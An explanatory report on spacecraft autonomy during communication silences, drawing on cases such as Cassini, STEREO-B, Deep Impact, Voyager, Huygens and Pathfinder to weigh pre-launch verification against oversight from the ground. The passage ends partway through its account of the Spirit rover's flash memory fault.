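# Autonomous AI on long-disconnected spacecraft: can verification before launch replace oversight from the ground?

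## What does ground control do for a spacecraft, and when can it not do it?

Ground control is the work that people on Earth do to keep a spacecraft running after launch. Nobody can visit a probe near Saturn to change a part, so controllers work by radio. They receive measurements from the craft through large antennas (the downlink) and send instructions to it (the uplink). Some spacecraft spend hours, months or years when no command from Earth can reach them and take effect, and some have no radio receiver. Any such period counts as a silence in this report, whatever the cause, even if the craft's signals still reach Earth. During a silence, the craft depends on hardware and software that engineers checked before launch.

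### The four jobs of ground oversight

Controllers observe a spacecraft, diagnose its faults, command it and change its software.

Observing means reading telemetry, the temperatures, voltages, pressures and computer states that a spacecraft radios home. Even for the International Space Station, which has a crew aboard and orbits only a few hundred kilometres up, nearly all analysis of sensor data happens on the ground, as Badger, Higbee and colleagues noted in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (2018).

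Diagnosis is slower, because one odd reading can have many causes. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how controllers narrow them down by comparing hundreds of data products from the telemetry with archived readings and the spacecraft's design information, and then propose a remedy. The paper comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Its general rule is that engineers put an automatic response on board only where a ground response would be impractical or too late. People on the ground handle other faults, and in both cases people find the cause and return the craft to normal operation.

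A command makes the craft use an ability it already has, such as turning an antenna or switching on a heater. Controllers often send a sequence of commands for the onboard computer to carry out over an extended period. Much of this work is routine maintenance. In September 2026, the team for Voyager 1, a NASA probe that left Earth in 1977, turned off three devices and replaced them with three lower-power ones at the same time. The team could not make the swaps one by one because the craft's plutonium generators lose about 4 watts a year and the devices also help keep it warm. Without this work, the mission would have had to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026).

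Reprogramming replaces instructions in the onboard computer, which changes how the craft behaves from then on. A command can sometimes work around a mistake in the software, but only new code removes it, and new code can also introduce mistakes. Morgan counts uplinked sequences and code updates among the risks to a healthy spacecraft. In one of Morgan's examples, a command accidentally switches off a radio receiver. In another, a command turns on so many components at once that the power fails and the computers lose their memory. A fair comparison with an unattended craft therefore has to include the risks of ground oversight.

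### How long a command takes

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, about 299,792 km a second, so the one-way delay *t* is the distance divided by that speed. For the Moon, *t* is about 1.3 seconds. For the Sun it is about eight minutes and 20 seconds. Voyager 1 is the extreme case: by NASA's calculation it reached one light-day from Earth at 5:16 a.m. US Eastern time on 18 November 2026, as Greenwood reported in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (2026). IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* gives the distance as 25.902 billion km, and the arithmetic is then:

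*t* = 25,902,000,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 86,400 s = 24 hours

The reply takes another 24 hours. In Strickland's *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (2025), Voyager project manager Suzanne Dodd explains that a command sent at 8 a.m. on Monday gets an answer at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The motion of the craft and the Earth in the meantime changes this by only seconds.

A command to Voyager 1 takes two days to confirm. Correcting a fault takes longer, because news of the fault has to reach Earth first. Suppose the first sign of trouble appears on board at time zero. The telemetry takes *t* to reach Earth, people take *D* to diagnose the fault and prepare a command, and the command takes *t* to go back. With a total wait of *W* for antennas to become available, the remedy reaches the craft at 2*t* + *D* + *W*. The result takes another *t* to reach Earth, so for Voyager 1,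 people learn whether the remedy worked at least three days after the fault.

Whether that is soon enough depends on what Badger and colleagues call the time to criticality: the time between the first sign of a problem and the point at which it critically affects operations if no person intervenes. With *T* for that time, controllers can save the situation only if

2*t* + *D* + *W* < *T*

Ground controllers could not have responded in time to one possible valve failure on Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter. Morgan explains that if the valve failed to close after an operation to raise the pressure in the tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the measurements arrived on Earth, since signals from Saturn take well over an hour. In this case *t* alone exceeds *T*, so more or better controllers would make no difference. Cassini carried its own automatic protection for tank pressure.

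Signal delay is often the smaller part of the sum, though. Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data in November 2023, and engineers restored normal science operations by June 2024, according to a NASA statement that Tangermann quotes in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). Most of those seven months went into *D*. Delay adds to *D* too, since every test command requires another round trip, and only about a hundred consecutive round trips fit into seven months. Designers can also work on the other side of the inequality. Badger and colleagues recommend simpler interfaces, less complex designs and more robust materials, all of which lengthen *T*.

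### Which silence removes which job

Silences differ in length and in whether anyone can predict them. They also differ in which of the four jobs they take away.

| Kind of silence | Observing | Diagnosing | Commanding | Reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Late by *t* | Works from old data | Takes effect late by *t* | Possible, but each check of new code costs 2*t* |
| Gap between antenna passes | Stops until the next pass | Continues on the last data | Stops until the next pass | Stops until the next pass |
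| Sun or planet in the way | Stops or becomes unreliable | Continues on the last data | Stops or becomes unreliable | Stops |
| Planned hibernation | Little or nothing arrives | Has little new to work on | Stops, unless the receiver stays on | Usually waits for the end of hibernation |
| Failed receiver | Continues | Continues | Lost | Lost |
| No receiver | Continues, if the craft transmits | Continues, if the craft transmits | Never possible | Never possible |

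Gaps between contacts are routine. NASA's Deep Space Network has large antennas at three sites around the globe, but many missions share them, so controllers contact each spacecraft at scheduled times. Longer gaps occur when the Sun is close to the line between Earth and a spacecraft, because the hot gas around the Sun disturbs radio signals. A planet or moon can also block the signals. Navigators can predict both kinds of interruption well ahead, which gives controllers time to load suitable instructions, but a part can still fail while the spacecraft is out of contact.

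In hibernation, controllers shut down much of the craft and plan few contacts or none, to save power, wear or staff time. Much can still go wrong on a large vehicle in this state. Badger and colleagues studied a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew works on the surface, and found that most subsystems would keep running during its "dormancy". They also found that many faults matter less with no one aboard, so the craft has more time to deal with them.

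Unlike a scheduled outage, a lost uplink has no known end date. Morgan lists several causes: failed ground antennas, interference, broken hardware on the craft, a mispointed antenna, or an erroneous command that turned a radio off. An onboard routine can correct some of these, but it cannot repair a dead receiver with no spare. Controllers may then receive telemetry for years and understand exactly what is wrong, yet be unable to act on it. Engineers who build a spacecraft without a receiver accept this limitation from launch.

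Voyager 1 is a recent example of the reverse case, in which observation fails first. On 14 November 2026 the mission team learned that the craft had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its carrier signal, the plain radio wave that normally carries the data, still arrived. From the carrier alone, IBTimes UK explains, controllers could tell that one computer was still pointing the antenna at Earth and that the transmitter worked. They suspected a separate computer, which gathers and formats the data. Controllers can still send commands after losing the data stream, so this is not silence in the strict sense. But with only a carrier signal, they have to choose those commands largely by inference, and on 27 November NASA was still trying to diagnose the fault.

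The month before, antennas failed to detect Voyager 1 at two scheduled contacts, on 18 and 19 October, but its signal reappeared on 20 October before the team had sent any command to deal with the problem. Controllers then learned that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had come on. The onboard software makes that swap automatically and puts the craft into a stable state in which it waits for instructions, which is the general idea behind safe mode. NASA JPL had not established what caused the outage, so it is not yet known whether the software ended it.

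### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its requirements, using testing, analysis and sometimes mathematical proof. A spacecraft can pass verification and still fail validation, which checks that the requirements themselves fit the real mission and the environment the craft will meet.

Under a JPL design rule, Morgan writes, designers keep automatic responses simple and predictable by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, that the next will not arrive before the response to the first has finished, and that any further alarms in between are symptoms of the first. Engineers can verify software against that assumption very thoroughly. But if two unrelated faults occur together in flight, the software will treat the second as a symptom of the first, as its requirements prescribe, and the craft may be lost. More verification would not have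 prevented this, because the software met its requirements.

Projects traditionally consider verification complete once a system is certified for flight, according to Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*. The paper covers the managing software for Gateway, which NASA designed as a station near the Moon that would spend long periods without a crew and in only intermittent contact with Earth. The Gateway team chose to continue verification in flight because, for extended periods, no human operator might be able to recognise a problem and intervene. Programs on board would look for behaviour that breaks a requirement or is heading towards a breach. This is some evidence that engineers who expect long gaps in contact do not want to rely on pre-launch checks alone. However, these programs compare behaviour with requirements, so they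 would miss faulty behaviour that follows a wrong requirement. This matters because most significant software faults, Dabney and colleagues report, enter a project early, when engineers are still defining what the system should do, and are typically found late.

### Three kinds of onboard software

How much engineers can check before launch depends heavily on how the software chooses its actions.

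Fixed rules are the oldest kind of onboard autonomy and still the standard one for emergencies. An engineer writes down a condition and the response to it. In the JPL designs that Morgan describes, a small program called a monitor compares a measurement with a preset threshold. It may wait for several out-of-range readings in a row before requesting the prepared response, so that a momentary blip triggers nothing. Engineers write every response before launch and can test each one. Combinations of rules are harder to test, because two rules that each work alone can interfere with each other.

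Engineers give a planner a goal, a list of possible actions, and a model of what each action requires and changes. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. Gateway's managing software includes this kind of planning, along with constraint checking and fault detection. A planner is useful on a craft that meets unexpected conditions because it may produce a sequence that no engineer ever wrote or saw. Engineers can't review every such sequence in advance, so they have to check the model, the search method, and a sample of plans. If the model omits the fact that running a heater and a transmitter together overloads the power supply, a correct search can return a harmful plan.

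A learned model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a large set of internal numbers, usually in a neural network, until the model's outputs match examples or score well in simulation. Engineers can test the model in many situations, but they generally cannot predict from these numbers what it will do in situations they haven't tested. The training examples or simulations also partly replace the written requirements used for other software, so a difference between the simulator and real space is a validation failure, which may be hard to find by reviewing documents.

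### What "substitute" would have to mean

Pre-launch verification can stand in for ground oversight only if evidence gathered before launch leaves a risk no greater than the risk with controllers available. A little notation makes the comparison exact. For a craft with controllers, let *q* be the chance that a fault arises which would end the mission and which the onboard software does not handle. Let *g* be the share of such faults from which controllers would rescue the craft, and *e* the chance that controllers lose it through a mistake of their own. When these chances are small, the risk with controllers is about *q*(1 − *g*) + *e*. For a craft that has to manage alone, the risk is simply its own chance of an unhandled fault, *q*′. The requirement is

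*q*′ ≤ *q*(1 − *g*) + *e*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *q* is 2%, controllers would rescue three-quarters of the cases, and their own mistakes add 0.1%. The risk with controllers is then 0.6%. To do without them, engineers have to reduce the chance of an unhandled fault from 2% to 0.6% and show before launch that they have done so. They might be unable to show this even if the craft is that safe. The evidence must also cover validation, because *q*′ includes losses in which the software met every requirement.

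This standard does not require perfection, and every deep-space mission already relies on it for some faults. Where the delay alone exceeds the time to criticality, as with Cassini's valve, *g* is zero and the absence of controllers makes no difference. The hard cases are slow faults, which leave people time to think, and especially faults that no designer foresaw. Morgan notes that automatic fault protection usually does not have to cover errors in hardware or software design, though designers may include such cover where it is practical. A craft built to that rule may have no onboard protection against a design error that testing missed, and its survival can depend on people who work out the cause from telemetry and send up new code. Without that help, engineers must find such errors before launch or equip the craft to cope with the ones they miss.

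## What does a spacecraft do when a part fails or no command arrives?

Spacecraft that nobody can repair in time carry fault protection, which is onboard software and hardware that detect a fault and start a prepared response. Nearly all of it follows fixed rules, and on most missions many of those rules put the craft in a safe state to wait for instructions. Some responses restore the craft without help. Others only preserve it until people work out what went wrong, so they lose most of their value when the craft is out of contact for a long time.

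### From a reading to a response

A monitor compares a reading with a threshold, and a persistence counter delays the response until the reading has stayed out of range for a set time. *A State Machine Architecture for Aerospace Vehicle Fault Protection* (Schulte, 2018) gives the example of a rule that responds if a position reading stays below 1 metre or above 2.5 metres for more than a minute. At about 0.75 minutes, one reading exceeds the upper limit but the next is normal, so there is no response. At about 1.75 minutes, the reading falls below the lower limit and stays there, and the response starts a minute later.

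Waiting for several out-of-range readings in a row prevents false alarms and adds only a short delay. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and, at random, one in a thousand is falsely out of range. A monitor that acts on a single reading will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If it needs three in a row, the chance for any given three is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and false alarms come about 32 years apart. Requiring more readings doesn't help if the sensor breaks and gives wrong readings all the time, so some monitors include logic to ignore failed sensors.

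In the usual hierarchy of responses that Schulte describes, a faulty unit first retries a command or restarts. If that fails, the subsystem's software switches to a spare unit, and after that the craft may switch to a full set of spare hardware. The craft enters safe mode last, when several of these steps have failed or the fault affects the whole craft.

The fault protection on NASA's Dawn probe, which explored the asteroid belt, had more than 250 monitors and more than 250 command sequences for them to start. Each sequence could switch other sequences and monitors on or off. With 250 monitors, there are 31,125 pairs that might trip together, and engineers can hardly test every pair in every order at every stage of a mission. NASA's independent software checkers ask, among other things, whether software will respond as expected under adverse conditions. In *Fault Management Architectures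 and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance*, Savarino, Fitz and colleagues (2015) call this a major challenge of fault protection. They also found that every mission's fault protection has a different design, so a good record on one craft is only limited evidence about the next.

### When the power drops

Safe mode alone cannot handle a loss of power, because the computer that runs it loses power too. JPL spacecraft therefore have a separate under-voltage response, which starts in the power electronics. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes this response to a short circuit in one of Cassini's three plutonium generators.

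If the voltage stays below the threshold for the persistence period, the spacecraft's power subsystem isolates all three generators, switches off all nonessential loads, restores the voltage and turns the essential equipment back on, including the main computer. Because the faulty generator has not yet been identified, the power subsystem sets a warning flag for each of the three. After the main computer restarts, its software reads the flags, checks the generators, reconnects the ones that work and clears their flags. It then runs the safe-mode response.

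The response needs nobody on the ground until that last step. The craft has power again, and the bad generator stays disconnected. Another Cassini program also worked without help from the ground. Cosmic rays occasionally tripped one of the craft's 192 electronic power switches, so the program checked one switch a second and acted if it found the same switch tripped on three passes in a row. For one instrument, it logged the event, commanded the switch off and turned on a replacement heater to keep the instrument warm. But engineers wrote the program after launch, because they had seen switches trip in flight.

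### Safe mode and the people it waits for

A craft entering safe mode typically stops its stored sequence of commands, switches off non-essential equipment and turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe. It also changes to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and so needs less exact pointing but carries little data, and then waits for controllers. JPL designed Cassini to hold this state for two weeks, by which time controllers should have been able to diagnose the fault and restart normal work. In the earlier inequality, safe mode lengthens *T*, the time before a fault becomes critical, but it does not find the fault's cause.

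Cassini went into safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and Morgan's account of 2011.

| Date | What set off safe mode | Morgan's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 1998 | A spare star sensor was out of line with the one in use | Unforeseen, and impossible to model in the test facility |
| 11 January 1999 | A setting in the attitude-control software was too sensitive | Only flight experience could reveal it |
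| 10 May 2001 | A stored sequence lacked a telemetry mode for the spare computer | Operator error |
| 12 May 2003 | A stored sequence lacked a pointing direction | Operator error |
| 11 September 2007 | A cosmic ray turned off a radio amplifier | Environment |
| 2 November 2010 | A cosmic ray hit an uplinked command, and the main computer switched to its spare | Environment |

People on the ground caused two of the six, and a third happened because a cosmic ray hit an uplinked command. A craft without controllers would have avoided those three. The other three could also have happened to an unattended craft, which would have had nobody to bring it out of safe mode.

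Even with controllers on Earth, the two weeks became too long once Cassini was touring Saturn's moons. It needed three course corrections on every loop, and a slow recovery could have let it drift off its planned route. Engineers therefore added an onboard software response that ran an hour after safe mode began and raised the downlink from 5 bits a second to 1,896, which helped people on Earth diagnose faults sooner.

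The Voyagers have relied on the same arrangement. *NASA Recovers Function on Voyager 2 Spacecraft After Minor Glitch* (Scharping, 2020) reports that in January 2020 Voyager 2 missed a routine roll that calibrates an instrument and put itself into a low-power state. Within days engineers had switched off a high-power system and turned the science instruments back on. In October 2024 a command to switch on a heater set off a similar response on Voyager 1, which switched from its main transmitter to a weaker one, according to *Voyager 1 spacecraft phones home*. The craft had not used the weaker transmitter to reach Earth since 1981, and at first the signal seemed to have stopped altogether. Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA* reports that engineers sent a command on 22 October to confirm which transmitter was on, and re-established contact two days later. In both cases the software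 reduced power use and engineers handled the recovery. Some faults also need new code, as Voyager 1's damaged memory did in 2024.

### Manoeuvres that cannot wait

A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit, or it will fly past. If a minor fault triggers safe mode during the burn, the mission may fail even though safe mode protects the craft. Schulte cites the Japanese probe Akatsuki, which went into safe mode while trying to enter orbit around Venus and flew past the planet.

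Engineers therefore switch safe mode off for such events or replace it. Their aim changes from "fail-safe", where the craft stops and protects itself, to "fail-operational", where it carries on despite the fault. Under the JPL rules that Morgan sets out, completing the event takes priority over the craft's safety until the event is over. If a fault interrupts an ordinary sequence, the software cancels the sequence and does not restart it, but a critical sequence pauses while the fault response runs and then continues. Every response therefore has to finish quickly and leave the craft able to continue. Engineers have to decide correctly in advance which faults the craft should continue through, because signal delay rules out a correction from Earth.

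Engineers prepared some of Cassini's fault protection for its arrival at Saturn only after launch. A month into the flight, a pressure regulator in the fuel system leaked at 1,700 cubic centimetres a minute, a thousand times the worst rate in testing. The project had formally accepted the risk of that failure before launch because it seemed so unlikely. Engineers had planned to pressurise the tanks a month before the arrival burn, check their behaviour and then turn off the over-pressure protection. Because of the leak, they instead had to wait until 70 seconds before ignition to open a helium valve. This created new risks, since the valve might stick shut or the regulator might jam open or closed. Engineers revised the fault protection so that the craft would switch automatically to a spare valve or regulator, and sent it up before the craft reached Saturn.

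The burn in July 2004 went without a fault, so it never triggered these responses. But without attention from the ground, Cassini would have arrived with fault protection whose designers had assumed the regulator would not leak.

### The command-loss timer

All of this assumes that the craft can hear its controllers. The command-loss timer covers the case in which it cannot. Cassini's version, which Morgan describes in detail, comes down to a short loop:

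1. Set a countdown to its full length, which for Cassini was several days.
2. Subtract one second every second. If a valid command arrives, return to step 1.
3. At zero, assume that the craft can no longer receive commands. Switch to a spare oscillator for the radio, run safe mode and pause for 15 hours.
4. If there is still no command, swap a radio part or an antenna, or turn the craft, and pause for five to seven hours. Repeat with the other combinations.
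5. After about five days and 20 hours, change to the spare main computer and start the response again.
6. If a valid command arrives at any point, stop, keep the configuration that received it and return to step 1.

The pauses give people time to try each new configuration. Each pause lasts at least about two signal round trips, and one round trip took roughly three hours for Cassini at Saturn. JPL engineers normally make responses switch themselves off after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. But the command-loss response repeats until it receives a command, so it is useful only while someone on Earth is still transmitting.

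The timer's only evidence is that no command has come. A broken receiver, a failed ground antenna and a controller who sent nothing all look alike to it, and so does a craft behind the Sun. This makes its length, *τ*, hard to choose. Call the longest planned gap between commands *G*, the time the response may need to restore reception *R*, and the time the craft can survive without a command *S*. Then

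*G* < *τ* < *S* − *R*

If the timer is too short, it resets a working craft during an ordinary gap in contact, and a reset is itself risky. If it is too long, a craft with a fixable fault stays out of contact and may be lost before recovery starts. When the planned gap is longer than *S* − *R*, no setting is safe, and engineers have to build a craft that survives longer.

CAPSTONE, a small NASA-funded craft orbiting the Moon, is the timer's clearest success. From 26 January 2023 it could not receive commands, although it stayed healthy and on course and kept sending telemetry. On 6 February, eleven days later, the timer ran out and rebooted the craft, which cleared the fault and restored two-way contact, according to NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue*. A shorter timer would have ended the problem sooner, but CAPSTONE could safely wait. Its team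 had originally planned a manoeuvre on every orbit, roughly once a week, but had found that the craft needed far fewer. A craft with an urgent manoeuvre due in those eleven days might have fared worse.

### A timer too short for its mission

NASA's twin STEREO craft watched the Sun from two sides, one moving ahead of the Earth and one behind. Each had two command-loss timers. One was in software, and controllers could change or disable it. The other was a fixed circuit that reset the craft after 72.3 hours without a command, and nobody could change its length or its response after launch. Three days had made sense, Ossing, Wilson and colleagues explain in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, because soon after launch the craft might have needed a manoeuvre every few days to avoid hitting the Earth, and controllers planned to make contact daily anyway. A fixed circuit can also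 reconfigure a craft whose computers have failed.

The two STEREO spacecraft had to last two years, and their designers hoped for five. In the eighth year both were about to pass behind the Sun, where no command could reach the leading one, STEREO-A, for 105 days. "STEREO was not designed for this", Wilson (2015) wrote in a presentation on the mission. A circuit on the craft would reset it after every 72.3 hours without a command, or about 35 times in all. Neither craft had gone through such a reset in almost eight years.

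Each reset turned off the star tracker, a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars, because the original safe mode used gyroscopes and Sun sensors instead. By 2014 the gyroscopes were wearing out, and the team kept them off nearly all the time. The team could not change the circuit, so it wrote commands that would run after each reset and put the craft into a new safe mode that spared the gyroscopes. Engineers tried these commands on a ground simulator with real flight computers, but the simulator could not fully reproduce the hardware reset, so they also ran the test on the spacecraft. STEREO-A completed the test in July 2014 with minor problems.

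The team then tested STEREO-B. On 28 September controllers commanded a reset, then sent nothing for three days. The timer ran out on schedule on 1 October. The signal dropped and came back exactly when the team expected, but disappeared a few minutes later.

Radio scientists later extracted a few packets of data from recordings of that last contact. The star tracker had been slow to find its stars again, so an onboard rule had switched on the gyroscopes. One of them failed within seconds but kept producing readings, probably of a rotation that was not happening. The team believes the software sped up the craft's flywheels to their limit to cancel this false rotation, then fired thrusters, which made the real spin worse. The solar panels turned away from the Sun, and the battery would have drained within a few hours. If the gyroscope had stopped producing readings, Ossing and colleagues write,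 the craft could probably have recovered.

A NASA review board blamed the loss of contact with STEREO-B on two sensors failing at once, a case that the one-fault-at-a-time rule doesn't cover. The timer's response had contributed to the double failure by restarting the tracker. According to *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (2015), the team could have fixed the problem if it had had telemetry and been able to send commands. The fix would have been to tell the computer to ignore the faulty unit, SpaceRef reports from the same account. That is plausible because a round trip took about 33 minutes and the craft had a few hours of battery, but the signal was lost within minutes.

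STEREO-A went behind the Sun in March 2015 with better protection. Its team had loaded a patch to block bad gyroscope data. The patch was in effect a small runtime guard of the kind engineers now propose for learned controllers. After the loss of STEREO-B, the team also cut the longest automatic thruster firing from seven minutes to 95 seconds and added commands to switch the transmitter's amplifier back on. STEREO-A came through all 35 resets. Its power ran low four times and one flywheel stopped responding, but each time fault protection turned it back towards the Sun.

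This is good evidence that a spacecraft can survive more than three months alone on fixed rules. However, the team had prepared those rules for that particular silence, partly using what they learned from losing the twin. Ossing and colleagues also think the resets themselves caused the power losses and the flywheel fault, and that an adjustable timer would have prevented both. They recommend one for future missions, but a mistaken command could set it to the wrong length, which cannot happen with a fixed circuit.

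Controllers regained contact with STEREO-B on 21 August 2016, on their 25th attempt and after more than 22 months without a signal. They spent the following weeks managing its weak battery and trying to thaw its frozen fuel, but could not stop its spin. They last detected the spacecraft on 23 September.

### A reset that does not clear the fault

Rebooting works when the fault lies in the computer's temporary state. If the cause remains after a restart, the craft reboots again. This is probably how NASA lost Deep Impact, a comet probe launched in 2005. Controllers last heard from it on 8 August 2013. *Deep Impact in trouble* (Lakdawalla, 2013) reported that they communicated with it only about once a week and that contact broke off between 11 and 14 August. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) suggested that a software fault had left the computers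 rebooting continuously.

Mike A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, told National Geographic (2013) that the fault-protection software itself would have misread any date after 11 August 2013 and set off the endless reboots. He described the cause to Spaceflight Now as an overflow in the onboard time. There is a conjecture, repeated in SuikaWiki's *Deep Impactの日時*, that the software counted tenths of a second from 1 January 2000 in a 32-bit number. Such a number has room for 2³² values, and

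2³² ÷ 10 = 429,496,729.6 seconds ≈ 4,971.03 days

which ends 39 minutes into 11 August 2013. The match is striking, but it is not proof. NASA's closing statement, which Lakdawalla (2013) quotes in *The Deep Impact Mission is officially over*, said that the exact cause was unknown and named computer time-tagging only as a potential problem.

On this account, a spare computer with the same software would not have helped, since the date was the same for both. The team had settled on a cause by 30 August, about three weeks after its last contact, but could not act on it because the craft could not take commands. While the computers rebooted, nothing kept the solar panels towards the Sun or the antenna towards the Earth. In principle, engineers could have caught the error before launch by setting the clock forward eight and a half years. But the mission had run for years past its design life,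 and test plans tend not to cover dates beyond that. Similarly, the STEREO designers had analysed the heating of the main antenna for only the first five years, and it became a danger in the eighth. For a craft that may keep operating after its controllers stop monitoring it, designers could close this gap inexpensively by simulating every date and orbit it could reach, however far beyond the planned end of the mission.

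### A plan for permanent silence

Voyager 2's engineers prepared for the possibility that the spacecraft would never again receive commands from the ground. In April 1978, eight months after launch, one of its two receivers failed completely. NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) reports that engineers later traced the failure to screws that were too long. A capacitor in the other receiver had short-circuited. That receiver could now lock on to a signal only within a very narrow band of frequencies, and changes in the spacecraft's temperature moved the band by more than its width, according to *Voyager Mission Telecommunication Firsts*.

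Voyager's command-loss response could only switch between a dead receiver and a badly impaired one. Controllers kept full command of the craft by adjusting the frequency of their transmissions to suit the impaired receiver.

They also loaded a backup mission, a stored sequence that would run if the second receiver failed too. The craft would have collected the least science that the project would accept at Jupiter and Saturn, including photographs, and sent it to Earth without further commands. Unlike in safe mode, the craft would have continued its work instead of waiting. The project kept the idea for the later interstellar mission, whose *Voyager 30 Year Plan* includes a "Backup Mission Load" in case the craft loses the ability to receive commands.

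Such a plan can contain only what controllers know when they load it. *Backup mission load*, an entry on the history site theLogBook.com, recounts that after Voyager 2 passed Jupiter in 1979, controllers replaced the first version with one for Saturn and Uranus. They could do so because the damaged receiver still worked.

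## What have controllers repaired that testing before launch missed?

Testing before launch missed faults on four spacecraft, for a different reason each time, and ground controllers later repaired them. Huygens's engineers did not run a test that would have exposed its fault. Pathfinder's engineers expected a lighter workload than the craft had on Mars. Spirit's team recorded evidence of the fault but did not look at it. On Voyager 1, a chip failed after 46 years in space, which no test before launch could have ruled out.

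### The Huygens radio link

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Huygens probe to parachute through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. The Cassini spacecraft carried it there. During a descent of about two and a half hours, Huygens would send its data to Cassini, which would store the data and relay them to Earth later. Because of the signal delay from Saturn, controllers would have no time to correct a bad link during the descent.

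Cassini and Huygens would be moving relative to each other at about 5.6 km a second. Such motion shifts every frequency in a radio signal by the same fraction, which is known as the Doppler effect. Here the fraction is

5.6 km/s ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.0000187

or about 19 parts per million. Huygens transmitted on a carrier wave of 2,040 million hertz (cycles per second). A much slower wave within that signal, the subcarrier, held the data and had a frequency of 131,072 hertz. The carrier would therefore shift by about 38,000 hertz and the subcarrier by only about 2.4.

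The Space Review reports that engineers at Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the link, allowed for the carrier's shift. But according to ESA's *Huygens communications package under investigation*, the subcarrier's shift, though small, was outside the range the receiver's tracking loop could follow. Cassini would have picked up the probe's carrier as planned but failed to decode most of the data. *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues, 2005) puts the potential loss at 80–90%.

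Engineers had calibrated the Huygens link before, but less thoroughly. The test that exposed the flaw, in February 2000, more than two years after launch, measured characteristics that nobody had measured until then, according to SpaceRef's *Huygens communications package under investigation* (2000). Boris Smeds, the ESA engineer behind the test, had to submit his procedure twice before the mission committee approved it, according to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response*. The receiver worked normally with no Doppler shift, but it lost data when the test applied the expected shift to the carrier, the subcarrier and the data.

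Engineers then confirmed the fault on engineering and spare models on Earth, according to ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000). They could presumably have done so before launch, so this case shows a gap in one project's tests more than a limit on testing in general. The journalist Furniss reported that the enquiry board criticised the "entire structure" of the European Huygens project.

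To repair the link, controllers had to observe the fault, diagnose it and send commands. A joint ESA and NASA task force spent the first half of 2001 modelling the link. Its plan left the receiver unchanged and instead changed the signal reaching it. Controllers replanned Cassini's first orbits of Saturn to reduce the Doppler shift. They also warmed Huygens for four hours before entry, because the clock that timed its data stream changed frequency with temperature. On 14 January 2005, controllers received every packet that Huygens sent on one of its two radio channels during the planned mission, plus about 70 minutes of extra data from the surface.

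### Pathfinder's resets

NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander reached Mars on 4 July 1997 with a small rover. A few days later, its computer began to reset itself, as *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997) describes. Each reset ended the lander's work for the day. Glenn Reeves, who led the lander's software team, gave his own account of the cause.

The computer ran many tasks, and a task with a higher priority could interrupt one with a lower priority. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, explains how this went wrong:

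1. The low-priority weather task took a lock on a shared list. The lock stopped other tasks from using the list at the same time.
2. Several medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock.
3. A high-priority task that distributed data from the instruments needed the same lock. It had to wait for the weather task, which in turn had to wait for the medium-priority tasks.
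4. A scheduling task, which ran eight times a second, found that the distribution task had missed its deadline and reset the computer.

Programmers call this priority inversion, because a less urgent task holds up a more urgent one. The usual fix is priority inheritance, in which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The lander's commercial operating system offered this feature, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default in this part of the software to improve performance.

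The team's tests before launch covered what it thought were the best-case data rates. On Mars, the data rates were even higher and the lander did more science, which made the fault more likely. This was a failure of validation, because the tests assumed a lighter workload than the real mission's. The team had seen the fault once before landing but could not reproduce it. It gave the problem a lower priority than the entry and landing software, and then ran out of time.

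Engineers did all four jobs of oversight in repairing the fault that caused the resets. They repeatedly ran the same activities on a duplicate system in a laboratory. They had left a debugging tool in the flight software that recorded what each task was doing. Reeves's *Priority Inversion* reports that the team reproduced the fault, diagnosed it and found the likely fix in under 18 hours. The fix changed a single setting, but that setting governed every lock of the same kind, so the team asked Wind River to analyse the side effects and also tested the change extensively itself. It then sent up only the differences between the old and new software, and a program on the lander applied them.

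Without contact, the resets would probably have reduced the work Pathfinder did, but the mission might not have failed. Reeves writes that the lander could have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including deploying the rover, if its radio receiver had broken on landing. The team had also designed the software to recover from a reset, and had tested it through several resets during the descent to Mars.

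### Spirit's full memory

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars in January 2004 and worked well until its 18th Martian day. It stored data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, a commercial software library built a map of those files in working memory. Reeves and Neilson explain in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* that the map also included deleted files. The map of a directory that had shrunk from 1,000 files to ten could still take up as much memory as a map of 1,000.

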